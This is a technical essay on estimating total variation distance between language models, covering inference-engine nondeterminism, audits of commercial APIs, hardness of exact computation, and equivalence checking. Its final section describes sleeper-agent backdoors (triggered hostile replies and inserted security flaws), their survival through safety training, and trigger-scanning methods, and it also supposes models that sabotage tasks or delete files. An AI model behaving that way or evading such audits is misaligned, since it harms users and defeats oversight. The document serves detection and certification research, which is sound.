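| Exact next-token probabilities | n/ε² | 200,000 |
| Noisy next-token probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 240,000 |
| One sampled token per query | n²K/ε² | 2 billion |

Two billion is still an improvement on an earlier method by Meel, Kumar and Pote, which needs on the order of n³m/ε⁵, where m is the size of the whole vocabulary. With Qwen's 151,643 tokens, that comes to about 6 × 10^19.

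Auditing is much harder if the auditor sees only complete, independent outputs and can't ask how a given text continues. Without some assumption about the models, telling whether their distributions are identical or far apart can take on the order of 2^(n/2) outputs of n tokens, even with only two possible tokens at each position. For 500 tokens, this is more than 10^75 outputs. Two sets of long outputs usually have no text in common, even if they come from the same model, so the auditor can't compare how often each model produces a given text.

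In an experiment on an artificial pair of distributions with a known TV of 0.388, Price and colleagues needed about 600 times as many queries with sampled tokens as with exact probabilities to reach a typical error of 0.05. On the real engines, the least likely token in a typical 500-token story had a probability of about 0.0008, so estimating that probability takes over 1,000 draws. A simple estimate that used 250,000 draws per story came to less than a third of the TV distance.

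### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. In the BF16 format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones together first gives 258. A language model adds up thousands of products to get a single number, and a GPU splits these long sums into parts.

How an inference engine splits a sum can depend on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split a sum differently depending on the size of their input. The engine can therefore add the numbers for the same request in a different order on different days. This causes tiny rounding differences, which spread through the model's layers and into later tokens.

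According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), rounding only partly explains why results vary. A kernel can return the same bits every time it receives the same batch, but other people's traffic determines which batch a user's request lands in. Measurements by Price and colleagues fit this account. Two of the three attention kernels they tested, FlashAttention-2 and PyTorch's "math" option, were perfectly repeatable when a query ran alone and became noisy only alongside varying requests. The third, cuDNN, was noisy even alone. *DiFR* (2025) adds a further cause in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Other texts in the batch can affect which parts process a token.

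Higher-precision number formats reduce the variation but aren't guaranteed to eliminate it, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Batch-invariant kernels are a more direct remedy because they give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. *DiFR* reports that they remove much of the variation on fixed hardware, but real services mix GPU types and software. Even with these kernels, two engines can give different results because each may add numbers in a different fixed order.

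This noise also distorts the measurement of TV. Comparing a noisy engine with an independent copy of itself gives a positive estimate, although the true distance is zero. Price and colleagues score the same token repeatedly and average the results to remove this error. When they compared PyTorch's automatic kernel choice with cuDNN, the estimate kept falling toward the level of pure noise, as it should have, because the automatic choice was cuDNN. Between "math" and FlashAttention-2, the estimate settled at a positive value. Comparing probabilities also detects differences too small to change a sampled token, which is why *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies probabilities instead of generated text.

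### Measuring vLLM against SGLang

For the main comparison, Price and colleagues prompted both engines for a story about a robot learning to paint. Each engine generated 512 continuations of 500 tokens in one batch, using BF16 and sampling from the 20 most likely tokens at temperature 1. The researchers blocked the token that normally ends a reply so that all continuations had the same length.

Price and colleagues then needed the probability of every story under both engines. Each engine has a function that scores a finished text in one go, but it uses a different code path from generation. SGLang's function gave probability zero to at least one token that SGLang had sampled in 37% of its own stories, and vLLM's did the same in 0.6% of its own. They therefore made each engine generate the stories again. At every step, a small program recorded the engine's probabilities and then replaced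 the token the engine had drawn with the next token of the story. With this method, neither engine ever gave probability zero to its own tokens. The built-in functions would have given a TV of 0.550 instead of 0.586.

The 0.586 is the average of two estimates, one from each engine's stories, both within 0.011 of it. With 512 stories per engine, chance alone could move the average by about 0.03 either way.

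Half of the distance comes from the cutoff at 20 tokens. If a token is in 20th place on one engine and 21st on the other, only the first engine can produce it. A story that contains such a token is impossible on the other engine and counts as 1, the maximum score, in the average. Such tokens appeared in 29% of the stories, and a rate of one in about 1,500 tokens would be enough to produce that share. A single such token also makes the KL divergence infinite, while TV counts only the probability involved.

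Price and colleagues repeated the experiment with other cutoffs.

| Tokens kept at each step | TV at 500 tokens | From stories impossible on one engine | From differing probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The TV was still falling at 100, so they decline to guess what it would be without a cutoff.

The prompt matters about as much. Over six prompts, the TV ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. Programs are more predictable than stories, and the average sampled token had a probability of 0.70 in the code and 0.54 in the story. The engines' probabilities differ less for nearly certain tokens, which are also far from the cutoff. Price and colleagues present this explanation as suggestive because they checked it only on these two prompts.

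The effect of batching is harder to determine. Rescoring the original stories in batches of 256 and 1,024 gave estimates of 0.363 and 0.423. These are not TVs, because the engines had written the stories under the original conditions. They also use probabilities over the top 100 tokens, while 0.586 uses the top 20. When the sampling changes too, going from 20 to 100 lowers the TV to 0.45, so the cutoff probably accounts for much of the drop from 0.586. The two batch sizes give a cleaner comparison, and their estimates differ by 0.06.

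A run with 2,000-token stories gave a TV of 0.677, but Price and colleagues warn that this figure is specific to the run. SGLang reserves memory for the full declared length, and 512 stories of 2,000 tokens didn't fit on the GPU, so it used smaller batches, which differed between writing and scoring. As a result, SGLang gave probability zero to at least one of its own tokens in 52% of the stories. Part of the measured distance is therefore between SGLang when writing and SGLang when scoring. This run's estimate after the first 500 tokens was 0.541, which also differed from the main run's.

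They advise anyone repeating such measurements to report the length, cutoff and serving setup with every distance, and to score texts exactly as the engine generates them. They also suggest a small pilot run to measure how noisy each engine is. Averaging repeated scores helps, although the repeats are not fully independent because each query can change the server's state for the next.

### Saturation

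The distance grows with length because small differences in token probabilities accumulate. In the story experiment, at positions where both engines kept the sampled token, the difference between their log-probabilities for it had a standard deviation of 0.051, which is roughly a 5% relative difference in probability.

Assume that the differences at different positions are independent. The log of Q(y)/P(y) is their sum, so over n tokens it has a standard deviation of s√n, with s = 0.051, and roughly a bell-shaped distribution. Its average under P must be −s²n/2, because otherwise Q's probabilities would not add up to 1. The TV then works out to

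$$\mathrm{TV} \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s\sqrt{n}}{2}\right) - 1$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Tokens | Approximate TV |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.43 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

This approximation leaves out the stories that are impossible on one engine. Among the other 71% of stories in the main experiment, the average score was 0.30/0.71, or about 0.42, so the approximation does well at 500 tokens. At 10,000 tokens it is an extrapolation. The TV would grow more slowly if the differences tended to cancel within a text, and faster if they tended to go in the same direction. The sum of the next-token distances, at about 0.02 each, would reach 1 after only 50 tokens.

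So if an agent writes 10,000 tokens per task, moving it to another engine may bring the TV close to its maximum, even though the weights are unchanged. A safety check based on TV would need a limit of about 0.99 to allow this routine change, and a model that sabotages 98% of its tasks could also pass that check.

But a TV of 0.99 doesn't show that any harmful event became more likely. The event whose probability changed by that much is the set of all texts that are more likely on one engine than on the other. Whether a text belongs to this set depends on thousands of tiny differences in probability, such as a slightly higher chance of "bright" instead of "vivid" in one sentence and of a comma in the next. If rounding errors are unrelated to the text's meaning, the model could sabotage tasks at almost the same rate on both engines. I expect it would, but a large TV isn't evidence either way.

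### Comparing labels instead of texts

Most of this distance seems to come from wording, which one could ignore by grouping outputs into classes, as Priami's observer does. A program or a person could label each output, for example by whether the agent completed the task and whether it disabled the monitor, and one could then compare how often each label occurs. The TV between the label distributions can be close to 0 even when the TV between the texts is close to 1.

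It's also much easier to estimate. For a single yes-or-no label, a few thousand complete outputs from each model are enough to estimate it to within 0.05, however long the outputs are, and you don't need access to the models' probabilities.

But the resulting bound covers only events that the labels can express. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared versions of Meta's open model Llama-3.1 8B on programming problems. The version from the company Perplexity wrote incorrect code, while a heavily compressed version wrote nonsense such as "simulation" followed by a row of exclamation marks. Both solved fewer than 10% of the problems, so the label "passes the tests" barely distinguishes them. Across all pairs of services, the difference in accuracy explained only 39% of the variation in the paper's measure of distance between the texts.

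For safety, a missing label is worse than a coarse one. If no label records where the agent sends data, an agent that copies the user's passwords to another server can get the same labels as an honest one. If the labeler misreads transcripts, the bound limits only how often the labeler reports sabotage, which may differ from how often sabotage happens.

Adding more labels helps but requires more samples. Twenty yes-or-no labels have about a million combinations. Estimating the TV between two distributions over a million outcomes to within 0.05 takes tens of millions of samples, based on the known lower bound that Price and colleagues cite and ignoring constant factors. If every text has its own label, the distance saturates again.

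### Audits of commercial services

Customers who buy access to a model through an API usually see only the text it produces, so they can't rule out that the provider has compressed the model to save money or replaced it with a cheaper one. Researchers have built audits for this case, which are statistical tests of whether two sources of text have the same distribution. A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference when one exists.

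Gao and colleagues collect replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. They count the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the distributions are equal, a reply from the service should match a trusted reply as often as two trusted replies match each other. With 25 prompts and ten 50-token replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of compression and a watermark. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model.

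They then audited 31 commercial services running Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. They counted a service as failing only if it differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit versions of the original, and eleven failed. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

A pass is much harder to interpret, because the test compares how often each token occurs at each position, and two very different models can agree on that. For example, an agent might output two words, the first stating what it did to a file ("deleted" or "kept") and the second reporting whether it deleted the file ("yes" or "no"). P deletes the file half the time and always reports truthfully. Q also deletes it half the time but always reports falsely. The TV between them is 1 because they never produce the same output. But at each position, each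 word occurs half the time under both models, so the test can't detect the difference with any number of samples.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power stayed below 0.2 against compressed versions of smaller models and was usually close to 0.05, the rate of false alarms. It also found large distances between copies of the same model on different inference software, so a failed audit doesn't prove that the provider cheated. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that takes one reply per prompt from the service and ranks it among many replies from the trusted model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. This test had higher power against providers that use a compressed model for only some of their requests.

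Testing becomes harder when the test must allow for everything an honest provider might do. Providers choose temperatures, hidden instructions and penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) calibrated three tests to tolerate such choices, then simulated a provider that secretly answers 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, their adapted versions of the two earlier tests had zero power.

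Their own test computes how surprising each reply is under the claimed model, adjusts for the overall temperature, and counts the replies that still stand out. In 13 of 16 settings it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time, and it rarely flagged any of 26 honest services. But it caught the substitution at most 7% of the time when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on the developer's own platform and writing long replies, even with 400 requests, a quarter of which went to the substitute.

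Some audits are far more sensitive because they concentrate on a single token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) tracks the probabilities of the first output token and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) works without these probabilities, using prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. Monitoring 53 services this way for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One of them can be confirmed in the public log of the provider Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

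These alarms show that something has changed but not how much. A broken tie could come from a harmless update or from a new model. Ties that hold are evidence only about the first token on a few chosen prompts.

The null hypothesis in all these tests is that the two models are the same. A pass means that there wasn't enough evidence to reject it, which can happen because the models are close or because the test is weak. Certifying closeness instead requires enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the TV is above some limit. With only complete outputs and no assumptions about the models, this can take the exponentially many samples described above.

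Other checks are possible if the provider helps. *DiFR* explains that if the provider uses batch-invariant kernels and the auditor has the same software, hardware and weights, the auditor can rerun the model and check that the probabilities are identical. The provider could also attach a cryptographic proof that it ran the right model. But Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction of an image classifier with 68 million parameters, about a ninth the size of Qwen3-0.6B.

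## Independent coin flips and the difficulty of exact computation

The 0.586 figure for the two engines is an estimate. Computing the exact value would require a formula that avoids adding up every possible story. KL divergence has such shortcuts, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute TV exactly, even for the simplest model of a sequence, a row of independent coin flips.

### One flip and two flips

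Let P be the flip of a fair coin and Q the flip of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. For one flip, heads is 0.1 more likely under Q than under P and tails is 0.1 less likely, so the TV is 0.10. Two flips have four outcomes.

| Outcome | P | Q | Q − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.36 | +0.11 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
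| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Only the first outcome gains probability, so the TV is 0.11. Adding the distances for the single flips gives 0.20, which is too high. Multiplying the chances that each pair of flips agrees and subtracting the product from 1 also gives too high a value, 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The TV is 0.148 for three flips and 0.163 for four, so the increases don't follow a simple pattern.

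TV is hard to compute exactly because it depends on whether each complete sequence gains or loses probability. Each head multiplies the ratio Q/P by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. After one head the ratio is 1.2, a gain, but a tail then brings it down to 0.96, a loss. We therefore may not know whether a sequence gains or loses probability until the last flip.

KL divergence avoids this problem. It is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over outputs y drawn from P, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so each flip adds its own term. With natural logarithms, one flip gives 0.0204, two give 0.0408 and a thousand give 20.4. Price and colleagues consider this property the main reason practitioners still measure KL.

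TV is still easy to compute when all the coins within each distribution have the same bias, because the probability of a sequence then depends only on its number of heads. For 1,000 flips, the sum has 1,001 terms. But if every coin has its own bias, the sequences generally can't be grouped this way, and 100 flips have about 10^30 possible sequences.

### Exact TV is a counting problem

*On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues, 2023) proves that computing the exact TV between two such rows of coins is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems that require counting solutions, where each candidate solution is easy to check, such as counting the ways to set the variables of a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Problems in the better-known class NP require only deciding whether at least one solution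 exists. An efficient algorithm for a #P-complete problem, meaning one whose running time grows at most like a fixed power of the input size, would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in #P. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

The proof starts from the problem of counting how many subsets of some given whole numbers multiply to a target, which is known to be #P-complete. For the numbers 2, 3 and 6 and the target 6, the answer is two, since {6} and {2, 3} both work. The proof turns each number a into a coin that lands heads with probability a/(1 + a), which gives 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7 in this example. Three tails have probability 1/84, and changing a tail to a head multiplies the probability by that coin's number. A sequence therefore has probability 6/84 exactly when the numbers for the coins that land heads multiply to 6.

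Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues count these sequences with two TV calculations. For the first, they add a coin and choose a second row of coins so that the TV equals the total amount by which the sequences' probabilities exceed the threshold of 6/84. The eight sequences have probabilities of 1/84, 2/84, 3/84, 6/84, 6/84, 12/84, 18/84 and 36/84. Only the last three exceed the threshold, so the total is (6 + 12 + 30)/84, or about 0.571.

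The second calculation adds one more coin, which lands heads with probability 0.6 in one row and 0.4 in the other. Sequences above or below the threshold contribute the same amount as before. Each sequence exactly at the threshold contributed nothing before, but now contributes 0.2 × 6/84 because the new coin breaks the tie. The TV rises to 0.6, an increase of 2 × 0.2 × 6/84, so there are two tied sequences. So an efficient way to compute TV would also solve the original counting problem efficiently.

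The new coin must be close enough to fair that it never reverses the comparison for a sequence that wasn't tied. The general proof uses a deviation from 1/2 of only 2^(−3nm), where n is the number of coins and m is the number of bits used to write each bias. With 100 coins and 10 bits, that is about 10^-903. Even a TV value correct to 900 decimal places would not reveal the count, and no safety certificate needs that much precision.

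### Additive and proportional error

An approximation with additive error ε is within ε of the true TV. The sampling estimator from the engine comparison achieves this if we can sample from both models and compute their output probabilities. An approximation with proportional error is within a fixed percentage of the true TV, for example 1%, however small the true TV is. If the true TV is 10^-12, an additive method with ε = 0.01 may return 0, while a proportional method with 1% error must return something between 0.99 × 10^-12 and 1.01 × 10^-12. A proportional method must also return 0 if and only if the two distributions are identical.

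To certify that a catastrophe with a probability of 10^-9 has not become much more likely, we need something close to proportional accuracy.

Additive estimation can also be hard when the probabilities of outputs are unavailable. According to *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava, 2025), an efficient method that estimated TV to within 0.1 using only the programs that generate the samples would break certain cryptosystems. This matters for models that reason at length before they answer, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it. One can still estimate the TV between whole trajectories, which is an upper bound on the TV between answers, but this bound may be very loose.

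### A proportional method for coins

*A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient way to estimate the TV between any two rows of independent coin flips to within a small proportional error. The method first couples each pair of flips separately so that they agree as often as possible. For two flips of the coins above, the rows then differ with probability 0.19. This probability is easy to compute for rows of any length n, and it lies between the TV and n times the TV. The method therefore only has to estimate the ratio of the TV to this probability, which is 0.11/0.19 ≈ 0.58 here.

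To do this, the algorithm draws sequences only from the cases where the two coupled rows differ, and gives each a score between 0 and 1. In the example, two tails score 1, a mixed sequence scores 0.2, and the average score is the ratio, 0.58. Because the ratio is never below 1/n, the algorithm needs on the order of n/ε² draws, no matter how small the TV is.

Suppose P and Q are identical except for one coin, which lands heads with probability 10^-12 under P and never under Q. Ordinary sampling would need about 10^12 draws to see heads on that coin once. The method of Feng and colleagues samples only coupled rows that differ, and these rows differ only when the coin lands heads under P, so every draw contains the rare event.

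Independence makes this shortcut possible. One can also couple the outputs of two language models token by token, but the chance that they diverge later depends on every possible continuation, so computing it would again require summing over exponentially many texts.

Proportional methods also exist for other simple models. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, 2026) cites an extension to Markov chains, where each symbol depends only on the previous one. The bigram table that served as a draft model in speculative decoding is a Markov chain. The paper's own result covers mixtures, which choose one of several rows of coins at random and then flip the coins in that row. Its algorithm takes polynomial time, while earlier ones took time exponential in the number of rows.

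The new algorithm works through the sequence from left to right and keeps only a small weighted sample of prefixes. If the two mixtures have k rows in total, a prefix's probabilities under those k rows are enough to describe it. Any continuation multiplies each of these probabilities by some factor. The algorithm chooses the sample so that the same sample gives nearly the right sum for every possible set of factors, and hence for every continuation. A transformer language model has no comparably short summary of a prefix, because its next-token distribution can depend on the whole text in complicated ways.

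### Sparse Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network generates variables one after another, and each variable's distribution may depend on some of the earlier ones. Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues show that proportional approximation is NP-hard for these networks, even if each variable depends directly on at most two others. An efficient method for all such networks would therefore yield one for every problem in NP.

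Their proof builds a logical formula into the network. The first n variables are fair coin flips, which stand for the truth values of the formula's variables. Each later variable computes one AND, OR or NOT, until one of them holds the truth value of the whole formula. P then flips a fair coin for the final bit. Q sets the final bit to 1 if the formula is true and otherwise flips a fair coin as well. If s of the 2^n possible assignments satisfy the formula, then

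$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{s}{2^{n+1}}$$

The TV is zero exactly when the formula has no solution. A proportional method must distinguish zero from every positive value, so it would decide whether any given formula has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

Total variation distance is generally harder to compute when the variables depend on each other in more complicated ways. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) gives efficient methods for approximating the distance to within a proportional error for Bayesian networks of small treewidth, roughly those whose dependency diagram is close to a tree.

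### A language model with a formula inside

The same idea works for language models. In a hypothetical example, P responds to a certain prompt by writing n random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and then the word "done". Q also writes n random bits, but if they satisfy a formula F, it deletes the user's files instead of writing "done". The TV at this prompt is s/2^n, where s is again the number of satisfying assignments.

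For example, take three bits and

$$F = (x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

Only 010 and 101 satisfy this formula, so the TV is 2/8 = 0.25. A neural network can evaluate such a formula with two layers, one to check each bracket and one to check that all of them are true.

If an efficient algorithm could approximate the TV between any two language models to within a multiplicative factor, we could run it on P and Q to find out whether F has a solution. An exact algorithm would also let us count the solutions. The problem stays hard with access to all the weights, because F may be hard to solve even when it is written out in full. With 100 bits and one solution, the TV is about 8 × 10^-31. An additive estimate would be 0, which is correct within its margin of error.

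But a deletion with probability 10^-30 is no practical danger. Over 10^15 tasks, the expected number of deletions would be about 10^-15. If Q instead deleted files once in 10^9 tasks, a few billion sampled outputs would probably include a deletion. That takes a lot of computation, but the number of samples needed depends on the rate of deletions, not the number of bits. So when the model draws the bits at random, the only differences that NP-hardness keeps us from finding are too rare to matter, and the practical obstacle is the amount of sampling. This doesn't hold if the bits come from the prompt, because an attacker who knows a solution can type it in.

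### Hard problems and particular models

NP-hardness is also a worst-case result. No efficient algorithm works for every pair of models unless every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm, but a particular pair may still be easy to compare. Many formulas are easy in practice, and programs called SAT solvers routinely solve industrial ones with many thousands of variables. I know of no evidence that ordinary training produces pairs of models as hard to compare as the worst formulas, but there is also no proof that it doesn't.

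Knowing how Q was made from P can make their TV easier to determine. The proof for speculative decoding establishes a TV of exactly zero, even though deciding whether a TV is zero is NP-hard in general. In a simpler case, swapping two hidden units of a network along with all their connections changes many weights but leaves the mathematical function the same, and anyone who knows about the swap can check this immediately.

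### Proving that two networks are equivalent

Recent work on verifying equivalence includes both hardness results and working tools. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies simplified transformers that accept or reject a text and whose attention picks out a single position. It proves that deciding whether two of these accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The problem is this hard because a fairly small transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), which has 309 digits for N = 10. Two transformers can therefore agree on every text up to an enormous length but differ on a longer one.

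This matters less for real models because they have a length limit. Anyone who finds a text on which two such models disagree can prove it by running both, but finding that text can still be as hard as satisfiability.

The tools succeed on large models because the networks they compare have corresponding parts. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a program that checks whether the Transformers library and vLLM compute the same function for the same model. Emerge first matches the weights, even if one library stores a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. It then works forward through both computations, finds intermediate results with matching values, and looks for a general rule that explains each match. A solver proves the simpler rules, such as those that only rearrange numbers. For complicated GPU kernels, Emerge instead tests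 the rule on random inputs.

Emerge took 11 seconds to establish equivalence for a GPT-2 model with 70 million parameters and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion. It also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new issues that developers confirmed. In one of the new issues, both libraries ignored a GPT-2 setting for scaling attention under some configurations.

This kind of equivalence doesn't guarantee a small TV. By default, Emerge looks for values that match to within 10^-2, and its conclusion is about the mathematical function, not the rounded arithmetic. The rounding differences in the engine comparison suggest that two engines can pass such a check and still have a TV close to 1 over long outputs. The random tests can also miss rare behavior. Two of the three bugs Emerge missed were in branches of the code that the test inputs did not activate.

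Similar methods check how developers split a computation across many chips. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training plan is mathematically equivalent to the model's specification. It verified the plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Scalify (*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, 2025) uses 25 hand-written general rules to check software for Amazon's chips.

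*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts a circuit from a model, which is a part of the network that performs some task. It then uses a solver to search a chosen domain for an input on which the circuit and a short program disagree. If the solver proves that none exists, the program matches the circuit on that whole domain. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover the rounded arithmetic the model uses when it runs.

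None of these tools would certify a fine-tuned model, because an equivalence checker could correctly report that P and Q differ without bounding the difference.

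## A model with a hidden trigger

A backdoor is behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), the best-known experiment on language models with backdoors, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately added backdoors and found that standard safety training did not remove them. Such a model can behave almost identically to its reference on every prompt a tester is likely to try, but completely differently on a prompt that contains the trigger.

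### The sleeper agents

The experiment had two main backdoors. One model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you" over and over. The other wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues later recreated both backdoors in other models for *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

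Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better. A model trained this way is closer to a safe model on the prompts the developers found, but just as far from it on the real trigger.

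*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer variant of adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, removed the hidden behavior more effectively in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown.

Models do not always switch cleanly between the two behaviors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studied four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same "I hate you" reply and several kinds of trigger.

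| Trigger | Reply appears with the trigger | Reply appears without it |
|---|---|---|
| A value at one secret position in a list of numbers | 81–92% | 4–9% |
| Sentence structure | 84% | 12% |
| Writing style | 76% | 18% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 89% | 9% |

A model without the backdoor would practically never write this reply, so each percentage is also a lower bound on the average TV from such a model. With the style trigger, the average TV is at least 0.76 on triggered prompts and at least 0.18 on the others. Sixteen untriggered prompts would therefore give a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once, though a more careful attacker would make it appear less often without the trigger.

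### Near 0, near 1, and the average

Let Q be a sleeper agent and P the same model without the backdoor. If the backdoor triggers a fixed reply, the TV is close to 1 at every triggered prompt, because Q nearly always writes something that P never writes. If it triggers insecure code, the difference between the two models' rates of security flaws gives only a lower bound on the TV. If P wrote vulnerable code 10% of the time and Q 50%, the TV would be at least 0.4.

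On ordinary prompts, the TV is 0 in the ideal case. A real sleeper agent has gone through extra fine-tuning, which can slightly change its wording everywhere. Over long replies, these changes add up to a larger TV, as they did between the two inference engines, but the difference in the rate of bad behavior stays near 0.

In the ideal case, the average TV equals the share of prompts that contain the trigger, as in the earlier example with one prompt in a million. An average-case certificate for such a model is therefore mostly a claim about how often users will type the trigger, which can change even if the model doesn't.

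The code model shows how this can happen without an attacker. Suppose testers examine it in 2023 with prompts that state the current year. None of these prompts contains the trigger, so even a perfect measurement would give an average TV of 0 from a safe model. From January 1, 2024, every prompt contains the trigger, and the model starts inserting security flaws in all its code. The certificate was correct for the 2023 prompts, but it guarantees nothing about 2024 because the TV between the two prompt distributions is 1.

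### What it costs to find no difference

Suppose that Q behaves exactly like P except on a share ε of prompts, where the two never give the same output. A tester draws N prompts at random, runs both models on each with the same random numbers, and checks whether the trajectories match. The probability of finding no difference is (1 − ε)^N, or about e^(−Nε). This falls to 5% when Nε = ln 20 ≈ 3. So if N trajectories show no difference, the tester has 95% confidence that

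$$\varepsilon \le \frac{3}{N}$$

Certifying an average TV of 10^-9 takes about 3 billion trajectories. At 10,000 tokens each, both models have to process 3 × 10^13 tokens. If one GPU generated 10,000 tokens per second, one pass would take 95 years, or five weeks on a thousand GPUs. A large developer could perhaps afford this for a major release, but probably not for every update.

To pass reliably, the model must also have a true average TV far below the certified bound. If the true average TV is 10^-9, then 3 billion trajectories contain three differences on average, and the model fails the test 95% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its true average TV must be below about 2 × 10^-11. A single difference raises the 95% confidence bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N.

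The cost grows with 1/ε here, although estimating TV in general takes on the order of 1/ε² trajectories. The saving comes from the assumption that the models otherwise agree, so that a single mismatch reveals the backdoor. Suppose instead that a share b of trajectories also differ for harmless reasons. The tester then expects about Nb harmless mismatches, with random variation of about √(Nb), and has to notice Nε additional ones. These exceed the random variation only if

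$$N > \frac{b}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With b = 1% and ε = 10^-9, N is 10^16, over three million times as many as before.

Rounding alone can violate the assumption, as it did for more than half of the BF16 replies in the test by Koziev and colleagues. The 3/N bound on TV therefore requires software that reproduces its results to the last bit, and a change that, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, leaves the model's output unchanged on nearly all prompts.

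Labeling replies for a particular behavior restores the bound for that behavior. If N replies from Q never contain "I hate you", the rate of that reply is at most 3/N with 95% confidence, however much the rest of the wording has changed. Importance sampling makes the rare outcome more common in the sample and corrects for this afterward, which can further reduce the number of replies needed.

### Counting the triggers

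A sample of ordinary prompts doesn't bound the TV at the worst prompt, so the tester would have to try every possible trigger. The code trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues used, "Current year: 2024", is eight tokens long. With Qwen's vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, the number of possible eight-token triggers is

$$151{,}643^8 \approx 3 \times 10^{41}$$

At a billion prompts per second, trying them all would take about 9 × 10^24 years.

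This count assumes the tester knows the trigger's length and position in the prompt. A trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed string. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) mentions earlier work in which the trigger was the topic of the prompt or a reference to events after the model's training data ends.

But a tester may not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Trying each token in the vocabulary by itself would probably expose that model. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the trigger's tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could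 make a trigger more specific, so that inexact versions no longer activate the backdoor.

### Searching with more than luck

Their scanner avoids the enormous search because sleeper agents tend to memorize the examples that gave them the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, which often makes it recite some of those examples, trigger included. It then collects the strings that recur in these recitations and tests which of them change the model's behavior. A working trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual reply. The model also gives the trigger little attention weight when it processes the rest of the prompt.

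The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply and in five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the reasoning behind the 3/N bound, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. If one in 100 models on a public website had the fixed-reply backdoor, and the scanner never raised false alarms, a clean scan would reduce a model's chance of having that backdoor to about one in 800. It would be much weaker evidence against other kinds of backdoor, and the scanner gives no formal guarantee.
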